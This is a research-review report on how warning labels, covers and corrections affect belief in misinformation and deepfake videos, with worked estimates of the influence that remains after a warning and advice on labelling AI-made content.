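Twitter's tag failed in 2021, an unusual result for a warning shown with a false post. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed research on labels shown at the same time as the content and concluded that they reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread.

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants saw true and false news posts, either with no labels or with labels on a high proportion of the false ones. The labels lowered belief in false headlines by 27% and sharing by 25%, according to MIT Sloan. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, belief still fell by 13% and sharing by 17%. A single null result from two groups of about 53 people is weak evidence against these findings.

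*From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence beyond text with an experiment with 1,004 people on TikTok videos, Telegram voice messages and posts on X. Both fact-checks and indicators of suspicious features lowered the perceived accuracy of misinformation. Community notes had a weaker effect, and the medium made no significant difference. As in the 2025 study of X, willingness to share did not change significantly. The benefits disappeared when the warnings were wrong, such as when they flagged accurate content.

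Tags sometimes fail. Zhang, a communication researcher at the University of Iowa, found that two types of Twitter warning had no direct effect on the credibility of a false post about immigration. A tag's wording also matters. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, tags that read "rated false" lowered belief in false headlines more than tags that read "disputed". Readers can take "disputed" to mean that the claim may well be right.

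Twitter nevertheless used the word "disputed" heavily. Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, collected 2,244 tweets with warning tags, nearly all from the last two months of 2020. The tag on 58% of them read "This claim about election fraud is disputed".

Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested "disputed" tags on four of Donald Trump's tweets alleging election fraud. Their 1,078 participants included 290 Trump voters and 673 Biden voters. The tags had no significant overall effect on either group. Participants who voted for someone else or did not vote believed the tagged claims slightly less, but that result was marginal.

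Trump voters who knew a lot about politics found the claims somewhat more truthful with the tag than without it. Blanchar and Norris had not predicted this and urge caution, partly because the result depends on a small part of their sample. They are more confident that the tags did not help with Trump voters. The claims were already among the most widely repeated in American politics, so most participants had probably made up their minds long before they saw a tag. People may not have such settled opinions about a new deepfake of a local mayor.

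### Why a cover might work

A cover could work better than a tag simply because more people notice it. Kaiser and colleagues' interviews support that explanation, since every student saw the red page but many missed or misread the icon. But noticing a tag is not enough, because in Blanchar and Norris's experiment only 47 people in the group shown tags said there were none, and excluding everyone who failed this check left the findings unchanged. If the only problem is that people overlook a tag, a platform can make it bigger or move it onto the picture, as the EU's Code recommends, without hiding anything.

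The effort of clicking may put people off, as Kaiser and colleagues suspect, or it may make them stop and think about the message. Only stopping to think would change what they believe about an item they go on to view. In a TikTok test that Gruzd and colleagues cite, a prompt reminding people to consider whether a questionable video was accurate reduced shares by 24% and likes by 7%. An interruption may therefore affect sharing more than liking, though this prompt combined a pause with a reminder about accuracy.

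Strength of wording is probably the most neglected explanation for the 2021 result. The cover accused the tweet's author of spreading misleading and harmful information, while the tag offered further reading. Clayton and colleagues' results show that a blunter tag can lower belief more in the same format. Gruzd and colleagues also cite Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman's analysis of Trump's election tweets, which found that labels in general did not change engagement, but labels that directly refuted a claim were associated with less engagement. Kaiser and colleagues' blunt and explanatory warnings had nearly the same effect on whether people sought another source, but wording could still matter for belief.

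Finally, a cover lets people choose not to look, whereas people have probably seen the picture by the time they read a tag on a visible post. This benefit can be large even if the warning persuades nobody.

Suppose 1,000 people come across the fake video in which Holt announces the sale of the park. With a tag, all 1,000 watch it and 300 believe it. With a cover, 400 scroll past and 600 watch, of whom 180 believe it. The cover leaves 120 fewer people deceived because fewer people watch the video. It does not make viewers better at judging the video, since 30% of them believe it in both cases.

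The 2021 study did not report how many people declined to view the tweet, so it can't show how much of this benefit a cover would bring on a real platform. Comparing only the people who watch would not answer the question either, because those who click through a warning may be more curious or more distrustful of the platform than those who turn back, and might have believed the video more readily even with a tag.

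### What carries over to an AI label

Nearly all of this evidence concerns truth warnings. A cover loses some of its advantages if a platform replaces "False Information" with "Made with AI".

Viewers should still be more likely to notice a cover than a tag, because a screen in front of a video is hard to miss whatever its wording. Clicking past it will also take the same effort. But the advantage of stronger wording mostly disappears, because "Made with AI" is no stronger a claim on a full-screen cover than in the corner of the picture. If the 2021 cover worked mainly because it labeled the tweet misleading, its advantage will not transfer to a notice with no information about whether the video is true.

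The choice not to look also loses much of its value when a cover says only that a video was made with AI. A warning that a video is false gives people a reason to skip it, but many don't mind watching one made with AI. They may click through out of habit, especially if the same cover appears on advertisements, cartoons and landscapes. Five of the 40 students whom Kaiser and colleagues interviewed said that interstitials were inconvenient or that people might tire of them, and one expected to turn them off if they appeared often. None of these experiments measured how people respond after seeing the same cover many times.

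A wrong cover also does more harm than a wrong tag. Both misinform people about a genuine video, but the cover keeps some of them from seeing it. Platforms often have to rely on automated detection or on what uploaders declare, either of which can be wrong, and Hartwig and colleagues found that warnings lost their measurable benefit when some of them were wrong.

For ordinary AI-made content, a conspicuous label on the item is therefore the better choice. It meets the EU rules and stays visible while people view the item, and no experiment in this report shows that a cover with the same AI wording would lower belief further. A cover makes more sense when the platform has grounds to call an item deceptive, or when seeing the item is part of the harm, as with a fake sexual image of a real person.

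If the platform can establish that Holt never announced the sale, it could put a cover on the video reading "This video is fake. Mayor Holt did not make this announcement", and keep a label on the picture for viewers who click through. If it knows only that the video is AI-made, it should label the picture as AI-made and wait to add a cover until it knows more.

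## Estimating how much a fake still influences people who were warned first

Some people will read a notice and watch the video anyway, whether the platform uses a cover or a label. Two papers published in 2026 come close to testing this. Viewers read a plain warning that a video was fake, watched it, and then judged the person it incriminated. In most of the comparisons, the warning removed between a third and two-thirds of the video's effect on their judgement. Understanding why a claim might still influence people who were warned helps to show how far this applies to real fakes.

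### Four explanations of continued influence

Psychologists developed their explanations for corrections that arrive after a claim, so a warning that comes first is a slightly different case.

The oldest explanation is that people reading a story build a mental model of who was there, what happened and what caused it. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas cylinders become the cause of the fire. A correction removes that cause, and people seem to tolerate a known error in their model more easily than a gap. This would explain why Johnson and Seifert's readers relied on the paint much less once they had the gasoline-soaked rags as another cause. A warning shown first should work better than a later correction, because viewers can keep the claim out of the model from the start. But it may work badly if the story already has a gap that the fake would fill. For example, if a driver has fled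 a crash and a fake video supplies the only name, viewers may use the name despite the warning.

Another explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they make a judgement. Both the claim and the correction remain in memory, but the claim comes to mind easily because it feels familiar, while recalling that it was false or where they heard it takes effort. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* explains that repetition makes this worse, because people are tempted to believe a familiar claim when they can't recall those details. If retrieval failure is the main cause, a warning should work well for the first few minutes, while people still have it in mind, and wear off over days.

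Supporters of the knowledge revision account go further and argue that people cannot delete a claim once they have taken it in. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* lists the account's five principles. People encode whatever information they meet, true or false, and related ideas later reactivate it automatically. New information that arrives while the old is active becomes connected to it, people integrate the two, and the two then compete for activation. The claim and the correction therefore both stay in memory, and the more elaborate one has the advantage. A viewer could remember a warning perfectly and still be influenced by the video. A one-sentence notice is less elaborate than a minute of video with a face, a voice and incriminating details, so some influence should remain even in a test straight after viewing.

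Finally, people may doubt the corrector. Ecker and colleagues summarise the view that a false claim keeps its influence to the extent that people find it more reliable than the correction. Someone who thinks a platform labels videos carelessly, for example, could reasonably give a labelled video some weight. If this view is right, a fake should influence people who doubt the warning and no one else. But *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) found that the corrector's credibility made a difference only to participants who had received an "inoculation", which prepares people in advance to resist misinformation.

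These explanations can all be true at once, and most older evidence fits several of them. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the mental-model explanation more directly. They gave 435 people in the UK a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died in the river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence against the company. Each reporter was either a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some participants learned this just before reading the reporter's statement, and others only afterwards. After each statement, the researchers asked questions to gauge how participants understood the situation.

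Participants gave their final judgements after a 45-minute delay. Those who knew about the reporters in advance agreed more with the accusation if the accuser was credible, and less if the person who withdrew it was credible. Among those who found out afterwards, neither reporter's credibility made a detectable difference. In both groups, how participants understood the story just after the retraction predicted their final judgements, as the mental-model explanation requires. But for those who knew in advance, their original understanding also predicted the final judgements directly, which suggests that the old version stayed in memory beside the new one.

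This result favours notices that come before the content, because people seem to use what they know about a source when they first make sense of a story, rather than afterwards. But the study is only loosely comparable to a deepfake warning. Hey and colleagues told people about a reporter's track record, whereas someone who learns that a video is forged has a much stronger reason to revise their beliefs.

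### Warnings before written stories

Researchers tested advance warnings on text long before deepfakes. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang gave 125 students a series of messages about a minibus accident. An early message said that the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home, and most of the students later read that the passengers were not elderly. Before the messages, some students read a general reminder that reporters do not always check their facts. Others read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect, with two examples.

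The researchers then counted how often students' answers drew on the passengers' supposed old age, for example by suggesting that frail people had struggled to get out of the bus. Students who never read a correction averaged 5.06 references, and those who read only the correction averaged 4.04. Adding the general warning lowered the average to 3.36, and adding the detailed one lowered it to 2.12. Students who had no warning but learned that the passengers were really college hockey players averaged about the same, at 2.22.

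In a second experiment, 42 students were given the detailed warning and also told about the hockey players. They still averaged 1.04 references to the false information, and 17 of them made at least one. Students who had read about hockey players from the start made none, so these references show that the false information continued to influence the students who were warned.

Students knew from these warnings that they might read something false, but not which message it would be. The students had to accept the claim about the nursing home at first and revise it later. A notice on a deepfake identifies the false item immediately, so one might expect it to work better.

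Averaged over many experiments, misinformation has only a small influence after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, which still appears to be the latest meta-analysis of this effect. Corrections did not entirely remove the influence, but the remaining effect was a correlation of −.05 (p = .045), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source or when people had seen it several times. The finding about credible sources matters for a deepfake confession, because it appears to come from the person who would know the truth.

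A newer meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín measured how much corrections reduce belief in false claims about science. It found a small average benefit that was not statistically significant (d = 0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed that result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied in December in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Neither side's figure measures how much a false claim still influences people after a correction, compared with people who never encountered the claim.

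### Three experiments with fabricated confessions

In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 Americans read a specific warning that the video they were about to watch "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of what deepfakes are. In the 60-second clip, John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. A control group of 100 people watched a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

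Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). Warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group averaged −0.40, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. The video also affected people's broader opinion of Carter. On a similar scale of how unsuitable he was for public office, warned viewers averaged 1.45 and the control group averaged 0.13.

The warning went further than an AI label by explaining that deepfakes show people doing or saying things they did not do or say. This came close to telling viewers that Carter had never confessed. A plain "Made with AI" notice may well reduce the video's influence less.

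Every viewer of the fake in the first experiment had read the warning, so the results show that the fake still influenced people, but not how much the warning reduced its influence. To measure this, the second experiment divided 275 Americans among seven groups, including 37 people who watched the fake without a warning, 34 who watched it after the specific warning and 48 in the control group.

The third experiment tested a different kind of fake on 223 people in the UK. In a two-minute video made with generative AI, a fictional vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confessed to her followers that she had been seen eating meat. Belief ratings averaged 1.04 among people who watched the fake after a warning, compared with 2.00 among people who watched an actor's real version without one. The warning helped again, with a very different story and technology. But everyone in this experiment heard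 the confession, so there is no baseline for calculating residual influence.

### Residual influence in the second experiment

Only the second experiment has all three groups that the calculation needs. The share of the effect that remains is the gap between warned viewers and the control group, divided by the gap between unwarned viewers and the control group. For the average guilt rating, that is:

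(0.62 − (−0.29)) ÷ (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 37%

Clark and Lewandowsky also asked people to explain their ratings, and counted those who leaned towards guilty and gave the video as a reason. One such viewer wrote, "He admitted that he took the money". The same calculation on that measure gives:

(47.1 − 10.4) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4) = 36.7 ÷ 76.1 ≈ 48%

| Measure | Unwarned | Warned | Control | Effect remaining |
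|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average guilt, from −3 to 3 | 2.14 | 0.62 | −0.29 | 37% |
| Judged him guilty because of the video | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% | 48% |

The two results differ because the average reflects how sure people are, while the percentage reflects only whether they answer yes or no. If the warning moves three viewers in a group of nine from "definitely yes" to "maybe yes", the average falls by two-thirds of a point but the percentage does not change.

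The estimate of how much influence remains depends on whether we compare average scores or the percentage of viewers who judge Carter guilty. Suppose ten unwarned viewers all answer "probably yes", which scores 2, while a control group averages 0 and nobody in it thinks he is guilty. Of ten warned viewers, five answer "maybe yes", which scores 1, and five answer "impossible to say", which scores 0. Their average is 0.5, so 25% of the effect remains. But half of them still judge him guilty, compared with all of the unwarned viewers, so by that measure 50% remains. A viewer who answers "probably not" also lowers the average more than an undecided viewer does, but both count the same in the percentage.

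Both numbers matter to Carter. He is better off if a voter moves from near certainty to mild suspicion, but that voter may still vote against him.

The experiment gives good evidence that some influence remained, but the groups were too small to estimate precisely how much. Rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics, run from about 10% to 65% for the average rating and from about 25% to 70% for the percentage of viewers.

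The figures also describe people who watched closely. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded viewers of the confession who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, a detail from the last few seconds. Someone who read the warning and stopped paying attention would probably have failed that check, and on a real platform might have scrolled past. The average influence could therefore be lower among everyone who comes across a labelled fake.

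Another 40 people watched the fake after a general warning that deepfakes exist. They gave an average guilt rating of 0.73, almost as low as the rating from people given the specific warning, although they were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think this video was fake. Some of the benefit of a warning may therefore come from general caution, which can also make people distrust genuine footage.

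### People who accepted that the video was fake

In each experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at viewers who accepted that the video was fake, and about half of them still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. Doubt about the warning therefore doesn't fully explain why people kept relying on the video.

| Experiment | Warned viewers who thought the video was fake | Those who still relied on it | Control group |
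|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bribe | 52 | 28 (53.8%) | 12.0% |
| 2, bribe | 47 | 21 (44.7%) | 10.4% |
| 3, eating meat | 30 | 15 (50.0%) | None |

The figure for the second experiment combines viewers who had read the general warning with those who had read the specific one.

In the first experiment, warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. Accepting the warning apparently made no difference. In the third experiment, viewers who accepted the warning averaged 0.67, compared with 1.04 for the whole warned group, so doubt about the warning may explain part of the video's influence there.

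The researchers grouped "maybe" answers with "probably" and "definitely", so viewers who only suspected a fake could count as having accepted the warning. Those viewers had some reason to give the confession weight. Membership in the group also depended on people's own answers, so its members may have differed from the other viewers in other ways.

Their explanations suggest that many judged the video for themselves. In the first experiment, 32 of the 52 cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, as a reason for thinking it fake, while 22 cited the warning. In the third, 24 of the 30 cited the video and six cited the warning. As fakes improve, people who look for defects will find fewer and will have to depend more on the warning.

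Retrieval failure is unlikely to explain these results, because people answered soon after reading the warning and could still say the video was fake. A gap in the story does not explain them well either. Nobody had told participants that a bribe had gone missing or that the police were looking for a culprit, so the story would still have made sense if they had left Carter's guilt open. Side-by-side storage fits better, since viewers seem to have remembered both "this is fake" and "he confessed". But it would fit almost any result in which the fake kept some influence, so these results are a weak test of it.

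The experiments also cannot show whether video is especially hard to discount, because no participants read the same confession as text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found inconclusive evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive, partly because many of the experiments did not compare them with any other kind of misinformation.

### A fabricated witness

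Two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK, followed in August 2026 in Spearing, Norgard and colleagues' *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Clark and Lewandowsky were on the team, so this is not an independent replication, but the design was different. The fake showed a witness accusing someone else of a crime.

Participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had seriously injured a woman. It included a statement by Christian Whittaker, a fictional local politician, complaining about the dangerous road. Most participants then watched a deepfake of less than a minute, apparently from a community podcast, in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker drive away. The control group read only the briefing and saw no video, which makes it a cleaner baseline than the muffled video in the bar.

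Half of the viewers first saw a warning, alone on the screen for at least five seconds. It said that the video had been flagged as a deepfake "and therefore the content is likely to be false", which combines what this report calls an AI label and a truth warning. The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him significantly more likely to be guilty than the control group did.

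The researchers tested whether a warning would work better if viewers also had a reason to distrust the witness. In the first experiment they varied her accent, expecting British participants to find her less credible with an Indian accent than with a British one. Instead, participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be fake, possibly because they could more easily hear flaws in a synthetic voice when its accent was familiar. The warning worked about equally well with either accent.

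In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with past convictions for fraud. The unflattering introduction lowered guilt ratings, but the warning removed less of the effect when the witness had a bad reputation than when she had a good one.

The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the fake's influence remained after a warning. The square root of the F statistic for two groups is the distance between their averages in standard errors, and these distances can be added together. Unwarned viewers who thought the witness was a respected doctor gave ratings about 25 standard errors above the control group's. The warning lowered their ratings by about 8 standard errors, or a third. For the witness with fraud convictions, unwarned ratings were about 15 standard errors above the control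 group's, and the warning lowered them by only 3, or a fifth.

| Introduction and warning | Approximate share of the full effect remaining |
|---|---|
| Respected doctor, no warning | 100% |
| Respected doctor, warning | 67% |
| Fraud convictions, no warning | 60% |
| Fraud convictions, warning | 50% |

The last row matches Spearing and colleagues' statement that even the warning and the bad reputation together cut the effect by only about half. In the first experiment, a similar estimate averaged over the two accents is that about 60% of the effect remained after the warning.

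The simplest explanation for the warning's weaker effect is that viewers who already distrust a witness believe less of her story, so a warning has less belief to remove. But even among people who had read the warning, ratings were about five standard errors lower when the witness had fraud convictions. Her honesty is irrelevant if the video is fake, because she never made the accusation. Many warned viewers seem to have kept weighing her words as if she had said them.

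Discrediting the witness would also be a poor policy for a platform, because the person in a deepfake is often one of its victims. Attacking her character would damage her reputation over something she never said.

More of the fake's effect remained here than in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, though that experiment's wide margins of error make the difference uncertain. This could be because the briefing left the driver unidentified and the fake supplied the only suspect. Spearing and colleagues favour this explanation, which suggests that a notice would work better if it named the real driver. They did not test this, and platforms will rarely know who the driver was. The phrase "likely to be false" may also have left viewers more inclined to believe the fake than a flat statement would have.

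The gap might also help reconcile these results with research on first impressions, where corrections often work better. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments on retracted information that had damaged someone's reputation. One found that the information still had a small influence, and the other two found none. Spearing and colleagues point out that studies of impressions usually describe several bad behaviours in general terms, whereas the witness in their study accused one man of one specific act. The two fakes of Ines Holt differ in a similar way. The boiler video mainly makes her look unkind, while the park video makes a specific claim about a decision.

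### Does a fictional case exaggerate the effect?

All of these people were invented, which may have inflated the results. Participants in the first two confession experiments knew almost nothing about John Carter except what they saw in the video. When asked whether he was guilty, they could reasonably have treated his confession as part of a story. They were warned that the video was fake within that story, but the story was itself fictional, and they may not have distinguished the two. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction" and accept that they cannot rule it out.

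They reply that people readily make moral judgements about characters in films, and that few would call a murderer in a thriller innocent because the film is fiction. They add that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence and its credibility, and showed no sign of confusion about what was fictional.

The comparison with films does not really answer the objection, and may even support it. A viewer calls a film character a murderer because the murder happened in the story, whereas Carter's confession, if the warning is true, did not happen even in the story. But someone who treats the deepfake like a scene from a film will call him guilty while knowing that the footage is fake, which is the pattern the researchers found. The written explanations do not settle the question either, because a person would write "He admitted that he took the money" whether the fake had influenced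 their reasoning or they had misread the task.

But misreading cannot explain everything. The specific warning nearly halved the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video, so many participants understood that the warning undermined the evidence. One wrote, "I can't say based on a fake video". The others did not have to reach a verdict, because they could have chosen "impossible to say".

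Spearing and colleagues' design weakens the objection somewhat, because participants also had information from a briefing, and a control group answered questions about the same case without seeing a video. But the case was fictional, so participants might have expected the politician in the briefing to matter to the story. The control group read about him too, but only people who saw the video heard anyone accuse him.

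The objection therefore casts doubt on the exact percentages but doesn't explain away the effect. Holt's voters would know things about her that nobody could know about Carter, which might help them dismiss a fake that was out of character. But those who already disliked her could find a fake confession easier to accept, and few would see a warning alone on the screen for five seconds before the video began. Until someone repeats the experiment with a real person and a real platform's label, a planner should assume that a fake will keep a substantial part of its effect on people who watch it after a warning.

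### What these experiments leave out about timing

Neither paper included a group that learned the video was fake only after watching it. Every warning came before the video, and the comparison groups received no warning, received a different kind of warning or were not exposed to the accusation. The results therefore do not show whether the same wording would have worked better or worse as a correction, or whether a second message after viewing would have reduced the influence that remained despite the first.

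## Deciding whether to add a correction after viewing

A message after viewing comes too late to meet the EU's labelling deadline, but a platform could send one in addition to a label. The best-known evidence for doing so comes from experiments with news headlines, in which people remembered a verdict better a week later if they had seen it after the headline rather than before it. This suggests a drawback of covers, which show the notice first.

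In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues ran two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media on a scale from 1 to 4. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag on a separate screen just before each headline. Another saw the tag with the headline, a third saw it on a separate screen just after rating the headline, and a control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

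People who saw the tags after the headlines misclassified 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, and people who saw them with the headlines misclassified 8.6% fewer. Tags shown beforehand led to 6.6% more errors in the first experiment and 5.7% fewer in the second. These percentages are relative to the control group's errors. If the control group had misjudged 12 of the 36 headlines, people who saw the tags afterwards would have misjudged about nine, and people who saw them with the headlines about 11.

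David Rand, one of the researchers, had expected tags to work best when shown before a false claim, because people would already know to disbelieve it. MIT News' *To combat false news, correct after reading* quotes him on his surprise. For advance tags, however, it reports only the 5.7% improvement and omits the experiment that found the opposite.

### False headlines and true headlines

The overall figures combine two errors, believing a false headline and doubting a true one. A platform that labels deepfakes mainly wants to prevent the first error, and the case for waiting until after viewing is much weaker for that error alone.

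| When people saw the tag | Belief in false headlines a week later, compared with no tag | Headlines of both kinds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.04 points higher (not significant) | 6.6% more, then 5.7% fewer |
| During | 0.08 points lower | 8.6% fewer |
| After | 0.12 points lower | 25.3% fewer |

For false headlines, the difference between showing tags during reading and showing them afterwards was 0.04 points on the four-point scale, in favour of afterwards, and was not significant (p = .154). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 points in favour of tags during reading to 0.10 in favour of tags afterwards. Both clearly did better than tags shown before reading.

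Much of the advantage of tagging headlines after people read them came from the true headlines. Tags at all three timings made people more likely to believe true headlines a week later, but tags shown afterwards had a significantly larger effect. A platform that follows the labelling laws would not get this benefit, because AI labels go only on synthetic media and genuine footage would carry no equivalent of the "true" tag.

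The effects on false headlines were also small. A fall of 0.12 points is equivalent to about one person in eight lowering their rating by one step, for example from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate", and no one else changing theirs.

The advance tags in this experiment also differed from covers because participants who read "false" still had to read the headline. On a real platform, some people would turn back at a cover and never see the fake. The tags also told participants whether a headline was true, not whether AI had generated it.

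The delay before testing and the amount participants had to remember may explain why advance warnings clearly reduced the influence of the fabricated confessions, while advance tags had no significant effect on belief in false headlines. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants saw one video and answered questions about it soon afterwards, whereas Brashier and colleagues' participants had to remember 36 one-word verdicts for a week. An advance warning could work well for an hour and be forgotten a week later, as retrieval failure would predict.

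### Guessing first and learning the answer afterwards

Brashier and colleagues suggest that the later tags worked as feedback. Participants read a headline, judged its accuracy, and then learned whether they were right. Earlier research on learning had found that people remember a correction especially well when they were confident in their wrong answer. They also remember a correct answer better when they guessed it with little confidence and were surprised to be right, so feedback can help even people who made no mistake.

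People who saw the tag first didn't have to guess whether the headline was true, so they may not have thought about it at all. Those who saw the tag and headline together could copy the tag's verdict into their rating.

This explanation is plausible, but if feedback alone explained the result, tags shown after false headlines should also have worked clearly better than tags shown alongside them. They worked slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

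The advantage of a later tag also depends on people making a judgement in the first place. Everyone in the experiment had to rate each headline, but someone scrolling through a feed may watch half a video without asking whether it is real. The researchers accept that such a person would have a weaker first impression for the feedback to correct, which would reduce the advantage. But they point out that false items are much rarer on social media than in their experiment, so a "false" tag might be more surprising there and easier to remember.

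There was weak evidence that tags shown after a headline helped less when the headline suited the reader's party, but even then they worked better than tags shown before or beside it.

People can easily forget feedback on videos. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge whether each of 40 videos was real or fake, gave them the correct answer after every one, and then had them judge the same videos again in a new order. Their accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0%, and with a second set of 40 videos it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%.

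People who had already been told the right answer for every video still got about a third of them wrong. In both sets, they mistook 39% of the fakes for real videos on the second viewing, down from 49% in one set and 53% in the other on the first viewing. They also changed nearly a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. The benefit of feedback may be even smaller, because some of the improvement could have come from practice and no group judged the videos twice without feedback.

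Forty clips of people speaking are hard to tell apart, so a viewer would probably find it easier to remember that one notorious video of the local mayor was fake. Hashmi and colleagues also measured only whether people recognised fakes, not what they believed about the people shown. Still, the study suggests that viewers who have read "this was fake" may not remember it when they see the video again.

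### A general warning before and a specific correction after

A platform can show both a notice before the media and a message after it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the two together in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, using a misleading article instead of a video.

In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a misleading one, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject from 0 to 10. The misleading article carried a human author's name for some readers and ChatGPT's for others. Naming ChatGPT as the author, which is close to an AI label, made no significant difference to how much the article influenced readers.

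Some participants first read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. This lowered their trust in AI but did not reduce the article's influence. Others read ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It had no detectable effect either, so showing a vague message afterwards is not enough to make it useful.

The second experiment, with 620 Americans, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. The explanation before the article was longer, at 301 words. This time some participants also read a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics.

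The published F statistics give a rough estimate of how much influence remained, as with the fabricated witness. People who read the article without any message scored about 6.1 standard errors above the control group. With the correction alone, the difference was about 3.5 standard errors, so roughly 57% of the effect remained.

| Messages | Approximate share of the article's effect remaining |
|---|---|
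| None | 100% |
| Explanation of AI's flaws, before the article | 70% |
| Correction of the article, after it | 57% |
| Both | 24% |

The correction significantly reduced the article's influence (p = .008) and the explanation did not (p = .071), but as with the cover and the tag in 2021, this doesn't show that the correction worked better. When Spearing and colleagues compared the two directly, the difference was not significant (p = .41).

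The combination worked better than either message alone. The researchers concluded that it eliminated the article's influence, because people who read both messages did not differ significantly from the control group (p = .142). But based on the estimate in the table, about a quarter of the effect may have remained, with a margin of error from zero to a little over half.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, because the early message explained AI in general and the later correction addressed the specific article. The researchers suspect that the early message made readers wary but didn't teach them enough to see what was wrong with the article's arguments. The correction gave them some of that knowledge.

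A later message could likewise give viewers of the park video the facts that an AI label leaves out. A cover could do the same, and this experiment gives no reason to think the facts would work less well on a cover.

### Late disclosure and trust in the publisher

A late notice can also affect how people see the item's publisher. This matters most for honest organisations that use AI to make accurate content.

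In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on topics such as melanoma and strep throat. Some participants saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited the post. Others saw no mention of AI, or a notice that said the CDC had not used it. The last group saw the posts with no notice and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. The posts were ordinary CDC material, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had been involved.

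People who learned about the AI late rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower on a seven-point scale than people who learned about it at the start. They also thought the agency was less transparent.

But the late notice revealed both that AI had been used and that someone had chosen to conceal it. Participants may have objected mainly to the concealment, in which case a neutral message such as "AI helped to make this post" would do less damage if shown at the same point. The experiment also can't show whether a late notice makes people believe a post less, because participants rated each post and answered questions about its contents before the notice appeared.

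Early disclosure had drawbacks too. It lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and people learned slightly less from them. The paper's summary describes this as "17% less information retained", which makes the loss sound larger than it probably was. The figure comes from a logistic regression coefficient of −0.19. Since e^−0.19 ≈ 0.83, the *odds* of a correct answer fell by 17%. Participants answered 6.32 of eight questions correctly on average, or 79%, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing those odds by 17% gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76%, a loss of roughly a quarter of one question.

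It is therefore sensible for a health agency to label AI content from the start, despite the small downside. There is no false claim to correct later. The consultancy that faked Holt's announcement might also lose the public's trust when a correction reveals what it did, but that is not a good reason for the platform to withhold the correction.

### Reputations after a fact-check

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues, seems to have found a belief echo for deepfakes of real politicians.

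*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the experiment. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in three surveys within a week in 2021 and watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake appeared to show Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch one appeared to show Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants.

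Viewers found both deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but they still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the deepfakes. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand. American participants who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her, although they found its claims no more believable.

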